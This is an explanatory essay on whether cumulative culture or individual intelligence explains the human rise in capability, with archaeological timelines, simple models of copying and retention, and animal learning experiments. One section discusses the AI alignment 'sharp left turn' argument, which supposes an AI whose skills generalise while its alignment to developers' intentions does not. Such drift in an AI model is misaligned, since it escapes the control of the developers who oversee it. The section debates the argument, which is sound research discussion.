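# Cumulative culture as an explanation of the rise in human capability

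## The rise in human capability and how culture might explain it

Cumulative culture is know-how that people learn from one another and improve over generations, until it exceeds anything one person could have invented alone. Many anthropologists think it explains how *Homo sapiens*, a tropical African primate, came to live on almost all of the Earth's land and to build technology that no individual fully understands. An older and more intuitive explanation is that people are simply cleverer than other animals. The two explanations overlap, since only a clever animal can learn a complicated craft, but they differ on where the knowledge comes from. The question now also interests people who forecast artificial intelligence, because some of their arguments depend on a particular interpretation of human prehistory.

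### The spread across the planet

Earlier human relatives such as the Neanderthals never spread beyond Africa and the temperate south of Eurasia, but modern humans quickly did. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) dates their departure from Africa into southwest Asia to between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago. People had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, a crossing that only one other land mammal, a rodent, has made. They were at the latitude of Moscow by 40,000 years ago, on the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 and almost at the southern tip of South America by 13,000. By 5,000 years ago they lived in virtually every land habitat except Antarctica and some islands of Oceania.

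Some *Homo sapiens* had left Africa much earlier, around 125,000 years ago, but those groups made no detectable contribution to the ancestry of people alive today. Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, looked for what had changed by the time of the later migration. They gathered 479 dated layers from African archaeological sites and matched each one to a reconstruction of its climate and vegetation. Then they fitted two models, one in which the range of conditions people could live in stayed fixed and one in which it could change. Because recent sites survive better than old ones, they redrew their sample 100 times to even out the dates, and the model that allowed change fitted better in 91 of them. From about 70,000 years ago people were moving further into forests and deserts, so the flexibility that helped them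 spread across Eurasia seems to have begun in Africa. Hallett and colleagues doubt that a single invention or a sudden gain in intelligence explains the later success, but we cannot tell from models of where people lived why they had become better at living there.

The emigrants were tropical foragers, and the northern Eurasian steppe stayed at −20 °C for months at a time. A typical mammal would have had to evolve to live there, but people sewed tailored clothing and built solid shelters. According to Boyd and colleagues, foragers could live in such varied habitats mainly because of cultural adaptations, with local genetic change playing a small part. The best-known genetic exceptions, Key (2026) notes in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, are the ability of some adults to digest milk and a blood-cell variant that protects against malaria. Both spread after farming began,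 long after people had settled most of the world.

Charles Perreault, an evolutionary anthropologist, has tried to measure how unusual the human range is for a mammal. He compiled range maps for nearly 6,000 mammal species and worked out how the area a lineage covers relates to its age, number of species and variety of body sizes. From those relationships he estimated that a typical lineage would need 88 million years and some 2,200 species to cover the human range, according to Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*. Humans took about 300,000 years and remained one species. Most of the expansion beyond Africa happened in the last fifth of that time, so the rate during that period was even higher.

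Perreault also compared the ranges of mammal species with the territories of human cultural groups. According to Arizona State University's *How humans took over the planet* (2026), he concluded that humans are generalists as a species and specialists as local groups. Hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari might not survive long in Greenland, nor Inuit in the Kalahari. This counts against the view that general intelligence is enough, because people would still have that intelligence in a new environment. But the calculation does not identify a cause, because it compares people with typical mammals and assumes that culture explains the whole difference. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter, told Scientific American that cooperation, language or individual intellect might account for some or all of it.

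Any proposed cause has to explain the capability surge, which is the rapid growth of human range, numbers and technology relative to the pace of genetic change.

### A short timeline

Technology began long before the spread. The dates below come mostly from Key's review of the Stone Age record and from *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025), which dates the first well-established appearance of 103 Paleolithic skills and practices. The dates for *Homo sapiens* and for farming come from *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* (Longman and Shaw, 2025). Nature Asia (2025) reported the early fire-making found at Barnham, in England.

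| Years ago | Earliest good evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Stone tools | Key |
| 2.9 million | Oldowan tools (simple flakes struck from a stone core) | Key |
| About 1.75 million | Hand-axes | Key |
| 780,000 at the latest | Use of fire | Key |
| 500,000 | Tools fixed to handles | Colagè and d’Errico |
| More than 400,000 | Making fire | Nature Asia |
| About 300,000 | *Homo sapiens* | Longman and Shaw |
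| 140,000 | Ornaments | Colagè and d’Errico |
| 65,000 | Bows and arrows | Colagè and d’Errico |
| About 50,000 | Main dispersal from Africa | Hallett and colleagues |
| 45,000 | Eyed needles; paintings of recognizable things | Colagè and d’Errico |
| 12,000–10,000 | Domesticated plants and animals | Longman and Shaw |
| 12,000–5,000 | Villages and towns | Longman and Shaw |
| 6,000 | Symbols for numbers | Colagè and d’Errico |

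Writing followed in Mesopotamia a little over 5,000 years ago. These technologies probably began earlier than the oldest finds. Key, for example, estimates statistically that the first flaked stone tools were made about 3.9 million years ago. Archaeologists also dispute when technology became complex enough to count as cumulative.

The pace of change seems to increase enormously toward the present, partly because of how it is measured. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, found that technologies appear to change faster when measured over shorter intervals, and archaeologists can usually date recent objects to shorter intervals.

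### Selection, learning and culture

Natural selection works on inherited differences. Genes that help individuals leave more surviving offspring become more common in the next generation. *The fundamentals of cultural adaptation* explains that a population entering a new habitat can draw on the genetic variants it already carries and on new mutations. The existing variants may not include the ones it needs, and useful mutations take time to arise.

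Within-lifetime learning is what a brain acquires between birth and death, such as a squirrel's memory of where it buried its nuts or a child's first language. It is far quicker than selection, but in most species nearly all of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and the young start again from what their genes provide.

Social learning is learning from others by watching them, being taught by them or studying things they have made. Culture is the information that passes between individuals in this way and affects how they behave. By that definition, many animals have culture. Colagè and d'Errico mention songbirds, fish, cetaceans and even insects, which learn such different things from each other as migration routes and choice of prey. The idea of cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on the last until the result is something no individual could invent alone, does not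 readily apply to other species.

Even an ordinary hunting tool can be very hard to invent. Boyd and colleagues describe how the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada made the bows they used to hunt caribou. The easy way to make a powerful bow is to make it long, from a springy wood such as yew. The Inuit had only driftwood, mostly spruce, along with horn and antler, so their bows had to be short. A short bow bends more sharply and is likely to snap if the maker thickens it for power. Inuit bowmakers therefore made the bow thin from front to back, wide near the center and tapered toward the tips. They also shaped it to curve backward when unstrung, which let it store more energy. Wood, horn and antler all resist squeezing better than stretching, so they lashed a web of sinew along the side that stretches. Bowmakers in central Asia attached sinew with glue, but the Inuit lashed it, probably because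 no glue they had would hold in the damp cold.

A gifted hunter might discover one of these tricks, but it is hard to believe that anyone would discover all of them, starting from driftwood, while also having to find food. Boyd and colleagues think that bowyers start from a bow that already works and make small changes, which the next bowyer inherits. The bow is also only one item in a kit that includes waterproof boots, seal-oil lamps, snow houses and harpoons with detachable heads.

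### Two loops, and why AI researchers care

Some writers on AI describe this history as one learning process inside another. The outer loop is natural selection, which adjusts genes a little in each generation. The inner loop is the learning in each brain from moment to moment. According to the inner-loop account, selection slowly built brains that learn fast, and those brains then made gains faster than selection did.

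Culture does change faster than bodies do, though by less than one might guess. Perreault compared 573 rates of change in artifacts, such as the width of stone points and the thickness of pots, with 503 rates of change in the bodies of animals. He expressed both in darwins, a unit that biologists use for the speed of evolution:

rate = |ln x₂ − ln x₁| / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average size of the trait at the start and at the end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. Over a thousand years, a typical artifact measurement changed by a factor of about 1.42 and a typical animal measurement by about 1.06, so culture changed nearly six times as fast in darwins. Over a month, the two rates are about equal. Rates per year favor animals that breed quickly, and when Perreault counted change per generation, taking a human generation as 20 years, culture changed faster over every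 interval. However, these rates only measure changes in size. Pots can get thinner because tastes change, and Perreault did not try to separate useful changes from neutral ones.

The account matters to people who think about AI because AI developers also run an outer process, in which they repeatedly adjust a neural network's internal numbers until its outputs score well. If human learning outpaced the process that produced it, a trained AI might likewise begin to gain abilities that its training never directly supplied. People worry most about how this would affect alignment, the match between what a system pursues and what its developers intended. The sharp left turn is a predicted sudden, broad jump in an AI system's capability, after which the system is no longer aligned.

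The phrase comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. His *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) uses human evolution as its central analogy. People reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, because brains that evolved for other purposes were good enough. But those brains did not adopt the goal for which selection had, in a sense, been training them, which was to spread genes. Even once people could understand this, they went on enjoying food and sex for their own sake, and they invented condoms. Soares similarly expects that an AI's skills will carry over to new domains but its good behavior will not.

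Soares also mentions the objection that what put humans ahead of other animals was "simply the invention of culture", but chooses not to argue the point there. Quintin Pope, a critic of the analogy, does argue it. In the exchange on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he denies that the causes of the human jump are a reason to expect one in AI. The dispute depends partly on what happened in human prehistory, which is a question more for anthropologists and geneticists than for computer scientists.

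### Three claims in one account

The inner-loop account, in the form that gives culture the leading part, is really three claims.

The accumulation claim is that human capability surged when learned knowledge began to persist and build across generations. Animals had already been learning for hundreds of millions of years, but if the claim is right, what they learned had not built up in this way.

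The unchanged-brain claim is that innate individual ability changed little during the period when human capability rose most. If this is right, a baby born 50,000 years ago and raised in present-day Toronto would do about as well at school as anyone else.

The slow-selection claim is that natural selection was too slow to steer what people learned and did, because by the time genes could respond to a new practice, people had moved on to another.

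These claims are often made together, but any one of them could be false while the others are true. Boyd and colleagues firmly believe that culture accumulates, but they also suggest that a growing store of useful knowledge favored bigger brains, which may explain why human brains grew so rapidly over the last 500,000 years. Whether that counts against the unchanged-brain claim depends on when one thinks the rise in capability started. Brains might also have stayed the same while people became more capable for some reason other than inheriting more knowledge, such as better cooperation, which is on Mesoudi's list. The milk-digestion and malaria variants show that selection can respond to a cultural change within thousands of years, but culture could still have accumulated. Even if selection is slow, it may have influenced the direction of cultural change in advance by giving people appetites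 and tendencies to copy some neighbors more than others.

The argument about AI depends on which of these claims hold. If capability surged because culture accumulated while brains stayed much the same, the surge is not an example of a learner suddenly becoming better at learning, and anyone who applies it to AI has to say what would play the part of cultural inheritance. If brains improved sharply, the surge is more directly comparable to the arrival of a better AI model. The slow-selection claim bears on the other half of the worry, which is whether a training process can keep control of the system it produces.

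The evidence also differs for each claim. Four kinds bear mainly on accumulation: explorers who starved among well-fed local people, islanders who lost tools their ancestors had used, children who grew up with little human contact, and the years it takes to become a good hunter. Rising IQ scores, the age of the first complex tools and the search for a late genetic change behind language bear on whether brains stayed the same. The evidence on slow selection is mostly genomic and concerns how quickly and how often genes have changed in response to changes in the way people live.

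## How knowledge accumulates across generations

Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that researchers introduced. The habit spreads from one animal to another, so it is a tradition, but no meerkat has improved on it. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, use this case to show that culture can persist without accumulating. They compared the definitions in the research literature and found four requirements behind all of them:

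1. An individual or group changes a behavior, or something the behavior produces.
2. Others pick up the change by social learning.
3. The change improves performance, for example by making a blade sharper or a route shorter.
4. This happens repeatedly, so that one improvement follows another.

In cumulative culture, later versions of a practice build on earlier ones and work better. Fashions in first names don't meet this definition, because a newer name works no better than an older one. Adding unrelated habits doesn't meet it either. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who introduced the term with colleagues in 1993, compared the process to a ratchet, a device that moves in only one direction. The comparison is a little too strong, since populations can also lose knowledge.

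Many researchers also require that the result be something no individual could have invented alone. The Inuit bow probably meets this requirement. Mesoudi and Thornton treat such a result as a possible outcome of accumulation and leave the requirement out of their basic definition. Cumulative culture in the full sense, which is what matters for the rise in human capability, must meet this requirement as well as the basic four.

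A simpler tool is sometimes better, so technology can improve without becoming more complex. *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that two studies cited as evidence of cumulative culture in humans did not measure complexity. One counted outstanding contributions in eleven academic fields, and the other traced inventions such as the transistor back to earlier devices.

### Why copying alone does not help

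Copying lets many people learn with little effort what one person worked hard to figure out. Boyd and colleagues think this does not by itself mean that a species able to copy should do better than one that cannot. The simplest demonstration is a model that the anthropologist Alan Rogers published in 1988.

In a simple model, people in each generation either learn for themselves or copy a random member of the previous generation. Correct behavior scores 1 and incorrect behavior scores 0. Individual learning always finds the correct behavior but subtracts 0.4, so a learner ends up with 0.6. Copying subtracts nothing. The environment has a 0.1 probability of changing between generations, which makes all the old behavior incorrect.

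Let p be the share of copiers and q the chance that a copier has the correct behavior. A copier is right only if the environment has stayed the same and the person copied was right. That person was either a learner, who was certainly right, or another copier, who was right with probability q. So:

q = 0.9 × [(1 − p) + pq]

which gives

q = 0.9(1 − p) / (1 − 0.9p)

| Share of copiers | Copier's payoff | Learner's payoff | Population average |
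|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One half | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Five sixths | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 95 percent | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

The first copiers do very well, because almost everyone they might copy has recently checked the facts. Their success makes copying more common, and for a while the whole population benefits. But copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may go back to someone who learned it before the environment changed. Individuals still do better by copying than by learning, so copying spreads until five sixths of the population copy and q has fallen to 0.6. If copying spread any further, learners would do better than copiers and become more common again.

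At that point the average payoff is 0.6, the same as before anyone copied. Boyd and colleagues compare imitators to students who cheat on a test, getting the answers without adding to what the class knows. They report that the result also holds in more realistic models, including ones in which people copy their relatives. A talent for imitation could therefore evolve and become very common without making a species any better at living in new places.

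### How copying can pay

Copying raises the average only if it helps the population produce more useful knowledge. Boyd and colleagues propose three ways it could.

People can learn for themselves when learning is easy and copy when it is hard. One hunter might happen to see which tracks a wounded polar bear leaves, while others never get the chance. Suppose, in the example above, that learning lowers a person's net benefit by 0.1 for a lucky half of each generation and by 0.7 for the rest, so that the average reduction is still 0.4. If the lucky half learn and the others copy, copiers are right about 82 percent of the time and the population's average net benefit is about 0.86. Nobody gains by switching, because an unlucky person would get only 0.3 from learning instead of 0.82 from copying, and a lucky one would get 0.82 from copying instead of 0.9 from learning. If nobody could copy, the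 average would still be 0.6.

Copying also lets small improvements persist, as they did in the Inuit bow. If a bow already works fairly well, a small random change to its width or taper has about an even chance of improving it, but a large change will probably ruin it. Adjusting a decent bow is therefore much easier than designing one from nothing, and people who inherit one can spend the time they save on improving it further.

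Finally, people can copy whoever is most successful. If your uncle's bow shoots farther than yours, you can copy its thickness, its taper and the way he plaits the sinew, even if only the plaiting matters. You might then combine his plaiting with the shape of another good bow and make a better weapon than either, without having invented anything. People do not need to know why a design is good, as long as they can tell who is doing well.

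The keel of the Greenland kayak developed through both gradual improvement and the copying of a successful man. When firearms reached West Greenland, hunters could not use them from kayaks because the boat veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, then fixed a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating a European rudder. The plate was noisy and its fastenings tended to break. Younger hunters copied it anyway, perhaps because of Reimer's reputation, but they made their plates so badly that they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, where the plates held the kayak steady enough for shooting. Over the next 50 years, further small changes produced the modern keel.

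### How much a population can retain

Improvements can build up only if later generations keep them. Suppose that each generation keeps a fraction f of the know-how it inherits and adds a new units of its own. If S is the stock of know-how, then:

next S = fS + a

The stock stops growing when each generation loses as much as it adds, so that (1 − f)S = a. It therefore settles at:

S = a / (1 − f)

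With a = 3, a small improvement in retention eventually makes an enormous difference:

| Fraction kept (f) | Stock settles at | Generations to get halfway from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 30 | About 7 |
| 0.99 | 300 | About 69 |

A species that was ten times as inventive (a = 30) but kept only half of what it knew would settle at 60, a fifth of what the less inventive species has when it keeps 99 percent. In this model, a species can end up with far more know-how than a more inventive one by forgetting less. The gains also take a long time to appear. At 25 years to a generation, 69 generations is more than 1,700 years, so a population might be able to keep a great deal of know-how long before it has accumulated much.

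Laboratory experiments partly support the emphasis on fidelity, meaning how accurately people pass on what they have learned. Participants take turns making objects such as paper airplanes, stone hand-axes and baskets, each learning from the person before. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, performance is more likely to improve along the chain when people can teach or talk. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that improvement does not always need accurate copying. If a finished tool clearly shows how it was made, later makers can work out the steps themselves. Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond social learning*, argue that accumulation depends just as much on people's willingness to give up old methods and on how often they meet.

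The formula leaves out a good deal. Most importantly, it assumes that each generation adds the same amount however much it inherits. Old ideas often suggest new ones, and people can combine them. If every inherited unit leads to b new ones, then:

next S = (f + b)S + a

The stock still levels off as long as f + b is less than 1. With b = 0.02 and f = 0.9, it settles at 37.5, not much above the original 30. But with f = 0.99, the sum is 1.01, and the stock grows by more than 1 percent every generation. A modest increase in retention can turn stagnation into exponential growth of knowledge. Mesoudi and Thornton report that more detailed models often produce exponential growth when people can combine ideas from separate traditions.

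As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Mesoudi (2011) included this growing burden in his models in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*. According to Singh and colleagues, boys in the New Guinean village of Langda begin to learn adze-making at 12 or 13 and may need ten years or more to reach the highest level of skill.

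The formula also treats know-how as separate units, although the parts of a technique may depend on each other. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, modeled techniques in which changing one part alters how well other parts work. If a technique has 50 parts and a learner has a 1 percent chance of getting each one wrong, about 40 percent of copies contain at least one mistake. A mistake does little damage if the parts are independent, but it can ruin the whole technique if they interact. The formula also leaves out the number of people who can learn from each other, which matters too.

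### Do other animals accumulate culture?

Homing pigeons meet the basic definition. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) describe an experiment in which one pigeon learned a route home over 12 flights and then flew it another 12 times with an inexperienced partner. The researchers then replaced the more experienced bird with a new one, and continued this way for five "generations." By the end, these pairs were taking shorter routes than birds that had flown alone or with the same partner throughout. As of 2018, this was one of only two animal studies that met all four requirements, and the other also involved birds. However, the best possible route is a straight line, and a single pigeon might have found it on its own.

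In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the one before and gave a better reward. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports that the advanced solutions spread among the children but not among the chimpanzees or monkeys. The children also taught, imitated and shared with each other a great deal, and the other animals did not. This is consistent with the idea that good transmission is what allows knowledge to accumulate, though the children differed from the other animals in many other ways.

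One of those differences may be a willingness to switch methods. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes experiments in which chimpanzees learned a laborious way of getting a token out of a box, then watched another chimpanzee use a quicker one. Few adopted the quicker method while the old one still worked. Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) gave children aged three to five a similar choice in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, and most of them switched.

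O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, explain how chimpanzees' reluctance to change methods could stop improvements from accumulating. Once one chimpanzee solves a problem, the others copy the solution, and then nobody adopts a better one because everyone already has a method. O'Madagain and Tomasello think humans escaped this deadlock through deliberate teaching, because an expert can press a new technique on someone who already has an old one. But when experimenters made the chimpanzees' old method much more laborious, most of those that had watched a skilled companion switched to the better one.

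Unlike these experiments, two studies published on the same day in March 2024 tested whether an animal can learn something from others that it could never have worked out alone.

In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues built a small box with sugar water under a lid. To reach it, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which earned no reward, and then push a red tab to turn the lid. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, but no bee opened one. Even training bees to do it was difficult, because they would not touch the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it. The researchers then paired trained bees with 15 untrained ones. Within about 13 hours together, five of the untrained bees could open the box, without ever getting a reward for pushing the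 blue tab.

All five bees that learned the trick had partners that squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose partners pushed the tabs separately learned it. Bridges and colleagues suggest that an observer following close behind a squeezing bee made the same movement, and so could connect it with the reward. If so, a bee can learn a technique it could not invent itself without anything as sophisticated as imitation.

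Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, put a kind of vending machine in each of two large chimpanzee enclosures at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, drop in the ball and let the drawer close. None of the 66 chimpanzees managed it in three months. The machines stayed in place for another eight months, and the researchers never found a ball inside. They then trained one female in each group. Over the next two months, 14 others learned the skill, and each had first seen it done successfully at least nine times.

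A statistical analysis of who had watched whom also suggested social learning, but the share of chimpanzees that had learned socially could have been anywhere from 18.5 to 100 percent. Conditions also differed between the two phases. During the demonstrations, the machine was on the mesh between the indoor and outdoor areas, and an experimenter handed over the food. These changes might have made the machine more attractive, although the chimpanzees had already tried hard to get into it.

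### Could they have worked it out alone?

Some primatologists doubt that wild apes pass on know-how at all. They argue that chimpanzee traditions consist of latent solutions, behaviors that any member of the species could invent in the right circumstances. A young chimpanzee might notice adults gathering around nuts and stones, learn from this where to look and what to play with, and then discover nut-cracking for itself. Neighboring groups could keep different habits for a long time without any animal copying another's technique.

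Good evidence supports part of this. Captive apes with no one to learn from have reinvented several supposedly cultural behaviors, including nut-cracking and scooping up algae. In one experiment in *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, chimpanzees without a demonstrator eventually found all but two of the methods for reaching bait. Apes can also fail to learn even when people show them what to do. The four captive chimpanzees in *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* did not learn the skill in any of six social-learning conditions, though four animals are too few to represent a species.

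Christophe Boesch, who studied wild chimpanzees for more than 30 years, argued that their techniques for cracking nuts, extracting honey and digging for termites appear to have been improved in several steps, because some populations use more elaborate versions than others. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* acknowledges that the argument's weakness is that it infers a history of improvement nobody saw. In another study, researchers left nuts and stones for more than a year in the range of wild chimpanzees that did not crack nuts, and none of them learned to. Critics replied that the animals may not have wanted the nuts.

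The 2024 experiments are strong evidence against the claim that only humans can learn what they cannot invent. The bumblebees failed to solve the problem on their own in as long as a typical foraging life, and the chimpanzees failed over months. These failures don't prove that the animals could never invent the solution, and Bridges and colleagues concede that one bee in a million might. Van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open whether their chimpanzees copied the technique or only learned which objects to use and where. More importantly, in both studies people designed the solution and trained the first animal to perform it. The bees and chimpanzees learned the solution but did not create or improve it, so neither study found an animal population producing cumulative culture in the full sense.

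The stricter requirement is just as hard to test on people. As Mesoudi and Thornton point out, nobody can raise a person in isolation to see what they would invent in a lifetime. Adults who take part in laboratory experiments have already learned a great deal from their culture, and they stay for only a few hours. Boesch complained that researchers applied a double standard to apes, since no one demands proof that human groups acquired all their differences through imitation or teaching.

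Ammie Kalan, who works on wild apes, and Claudio Tennie, a leading proponent of latent solutions, come from opposite sides of the debate. In *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (2026), they agree that all the great apes have culture and say the remaining dispute is over which kinds of social learning produce it. They also caution against assuming that captive apes always underperform. Living with people can make apes more curious and better at using tools, while captivity and early trauma may hold them back, so an experiment in a zoo or sanctuary could overestimate or underestimate apes' abilities.

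### Culture that does not run out

In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) concluded that accumulation alone cannot be what sets humans apart if pigeons can also accumulate improvements. They compared human culture with animal culture, epigenetic inheritance (in which offspring inherit changes in how genes work without changes to the genes themselves), and the effects that parents' condition or behavior can have on their young. They found that gradual change and accurate transmission also occur outside human culture. After considering seven other possible explanations for human culture's power, they settled on open-endedness, the ability to go on producing new forms without reaching a limit.

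Thomas Morgan gives two examples of accumulation in other animals in Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024). A young leafcutter queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus when she founds a colony, and ants have done this for so long that their fungus now differs genetically from the wild kind. Humpback whales' songs spread between groups and grow more complex. Morgan thinks that such systems eventually hit constraints and stop developing, but that human culture does not. The whale songs are a better example of culture than the fungus, which the queen inherits but does not learn from other ants.

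Mesoudi and Thornton listed several features of human culture that nobody had found in other animals. Skills can depend on earlier skills, as calculus does on arithmetic. A tradition can branch, and people can combine the branches. People can also put an invention to a new use, as shipbuilders did when they adapted the iron hinges of cathedral doors for rudders. An invention can create a new problem to solve, as cars did for the makers of rubber tires. They suspected that these features, more than basic accumulation, explain human success.

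In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (2021), Maxime Derex distinguishes improving a technique that relies on a given set of natural phenomena from making use of new phenomena. A better bow still stores energy in bent wood, for instance, whereas a gun releases energy from gunpowder. Refinement eventually reaches a limit, but each new phenomenon gives people something else to refine. Derex attributes the diversity and complexity of human culture to the use of new phenomena.

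Not everyone accepts that animals meet even the weaker standard for cumulative culture. *The transition from animal to human culture* maintains that animal traditions spread and persist but generally do not improve. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the proposed animal cases controversial and says they typically lack a sustained increase in complexity, though it presents open-endedness as a promising way to reframe the debate. Much of this disagreement is about whether to apply the term "cumulative culture" to a small improvement that soon stops. Both sides think that only human culture has kept growing.

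Why it did so is harder to explain. Many models of cultural growth behave like the formula with f + b, in which knowledge grows forever as long as people add it faster than they lose it. Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, object that such models assume the endless growth they are meant to explain. More knowledge is not always useful, and a society may do better to keep its techniques as they are or simplify them.

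One model represents a society's culture as a string of 0s and 1s and the problems it faces as another. The better the two strings match, the more resources the society has. Longer strings offer larger rewards but take more resources to maintain. The society uses its resources to change both strings. Most simulated societies ran out of resources and stopped changing. Growth continued only in rare cases, when the problems and the solutions evolved together. This required enough selection on both to keep them matched and enough randomness to keep them changing. The model is too abstract to show what happened in prehistory, but it shows that the ability to pass things on does not guarantee lasting growth.

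If other animals can retain a few improvements, human capability must have surged when knowledge could keep building on itself, not simply when learned knowledge began to persist. That may have required more than better copying. Morgan thinks it also depended on an ability of the individual mind. He suspects that other animals cannot easily plan nested sequences of actions, and that this limits what their cultures can become. Making his sons' breakfast, for example, means gathering the equipment, cooking the food and serving it, and each of those goals has its own steps that he must do in order. If he is right, human culture grew without limit partly because individual humans could plan such sequences.

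## Individual intelligence and learning from others as rival explanations

The Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos by smoking them out of their burrows. The hunters know a burrow is occupied when they see insects around the entrance. They light a crust from old termite nests, which burns slowly and gives off thick smoke. When smoke comes out of the other holes, they plug them, and they listen at the ground for the animal. Once, after the hunters had dug several holes without finding the animal, one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so that his companions could hear where the knot was. They dug there and found the armadillo.

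In *The cognitive niche*, Pinker (2010) quotes this account from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon as an example of human ingenuity. He notes that the hunters had inherited some of the method and improvised the rest. Everyone in this debate accepts that people do both, but they disagree about how much each contributes to human success.

### What each explanation assumes

The simplest explanation is general intelligence. Human brains are about three times the size of other great apes' brains, and a bigger brain may improve every mental ability, including memory, learning speed and planning. If so, people should outperform apes by about the same margin on every kind of problem.

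John Tooby and Irven DeVore introduced a more specific idea, the cognitive niche, in 1987. Nearly everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, is part of another organism that has evolved ways to avoid being eaten, such as speed, armor or poison. Nonhuman animals overcome these defenses by evolving better weapons or stronger livers, which takes many generations. People can reason about cause and effect, so they can invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime, while their prey can respond only by evolving. This advantage works in any habitat. Tooby and Leda Cosmides call the ability "improvisational intelligence."

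Pinker's explanation combines causal reasoning, language, and cooperation between non-relatives, and he argues that each makes the others more valuable. A hunter who teaches someone a technique still has it, and language makes teaching easy, so know-how is ideal for trading. Pinker thinks minds suited to foraging could later do science because people reuse their reasoning about space and force for abstract subjects, as when they say that a meeting "went from" three to four o'clock. But he accepts that scientific thinking does not come naturally and that people have had to learn it through history and education.

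Boyd and colleagues base their cultural niche view on cases like the Inuit bow. They argue that foragers need more know-how, such as how to make these bows, than anyone could discover alone, but that people can copy it without understanding it. If they are right, intelligence alone cannot explain how humans settled the planet.

These positions overlap. Pinker agrees that people build on one another's discoveries, and Tooby and Cosmides have written of a "ratchet-like accumulation of knowledge." Boyd and colleagues think the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Pinker asks how human mental abilities evolved, and considers it superfluous to give cultural evolution a primary role in that. Boyd and colleagues ask how people with those abilities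 managed to live almost everywhere. Someone could accept both answers.

Boyd and colleagues disagree with Pinker about how people acquire and understand techniques. According to Boyd and colleagues, the cognitive niche implies that somebody worked out why a technique works and that others learned the reason along with the technique. The cultural niche implies that people often use good techniques without knowing why they work, and that capable newcomers will struggle in a habitat where local people do well. Pinker proposes a genetic test. He expects that natural selection favored many genes that mainly affect intelligence, language or social life. Finding such genes would count against the view that all of human cognition comes from culture, but Boyd and colleagues do not hold that view, since they think culture itself favored genetic changes.

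### The meanings of "cultural intelligence"

Researchers use the phrase "cultural intelligence hypothesis" for several claims that are easy to confuse.

In developmental psychology, the explanation based on learning from others focuses on young children. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) propose that humans have evolved special skills for communicating, learning from others and understanding what others think. These skills appear early, and children use them to learn everything else their society knows. Scott Phillips (2022) cautions that people may be predisposed to learn from others even if natural selection did not shape their minds for that purpose.

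Primatologists usually use the term "cultural intelligence hypothesis" for a claim about how intelligence evolves in many species. The idea goes back to Whiten and van Schaik's *The evolution of animal 'cultures' and social intelligence* (2007). If animals have many opportunities to learn from each other, selection favors brains that learn well, and those brains are also better at solving problems alone. On this view, culture makes individuals smarter, so culture and individual intelligence are not rival explanations.

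In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) tested whether more sociable species evolve to be more intelligent. They compared zoo-housed Sumatran orangutans with Bornean ones, which are less sociable in the wild. As predicted, the Sumatrans solved problems better. They also explored more cautiously. However, two species can differ for many reasons, so comparing one pair cannot show that sociability caused the difference.

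There is also the theoretical difficulty that an animal that can copy has less need to think for itself, which *When does cultural transmission favour or instead substitute for general intelligence?* (2017) describes as a paradox. *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* (Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues, 2025) similarly points out that group life can reduce uncertainty as well as create it. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* asks why animals would live in groups and grow large brains just to exchange information, given the major disadvantages of both.

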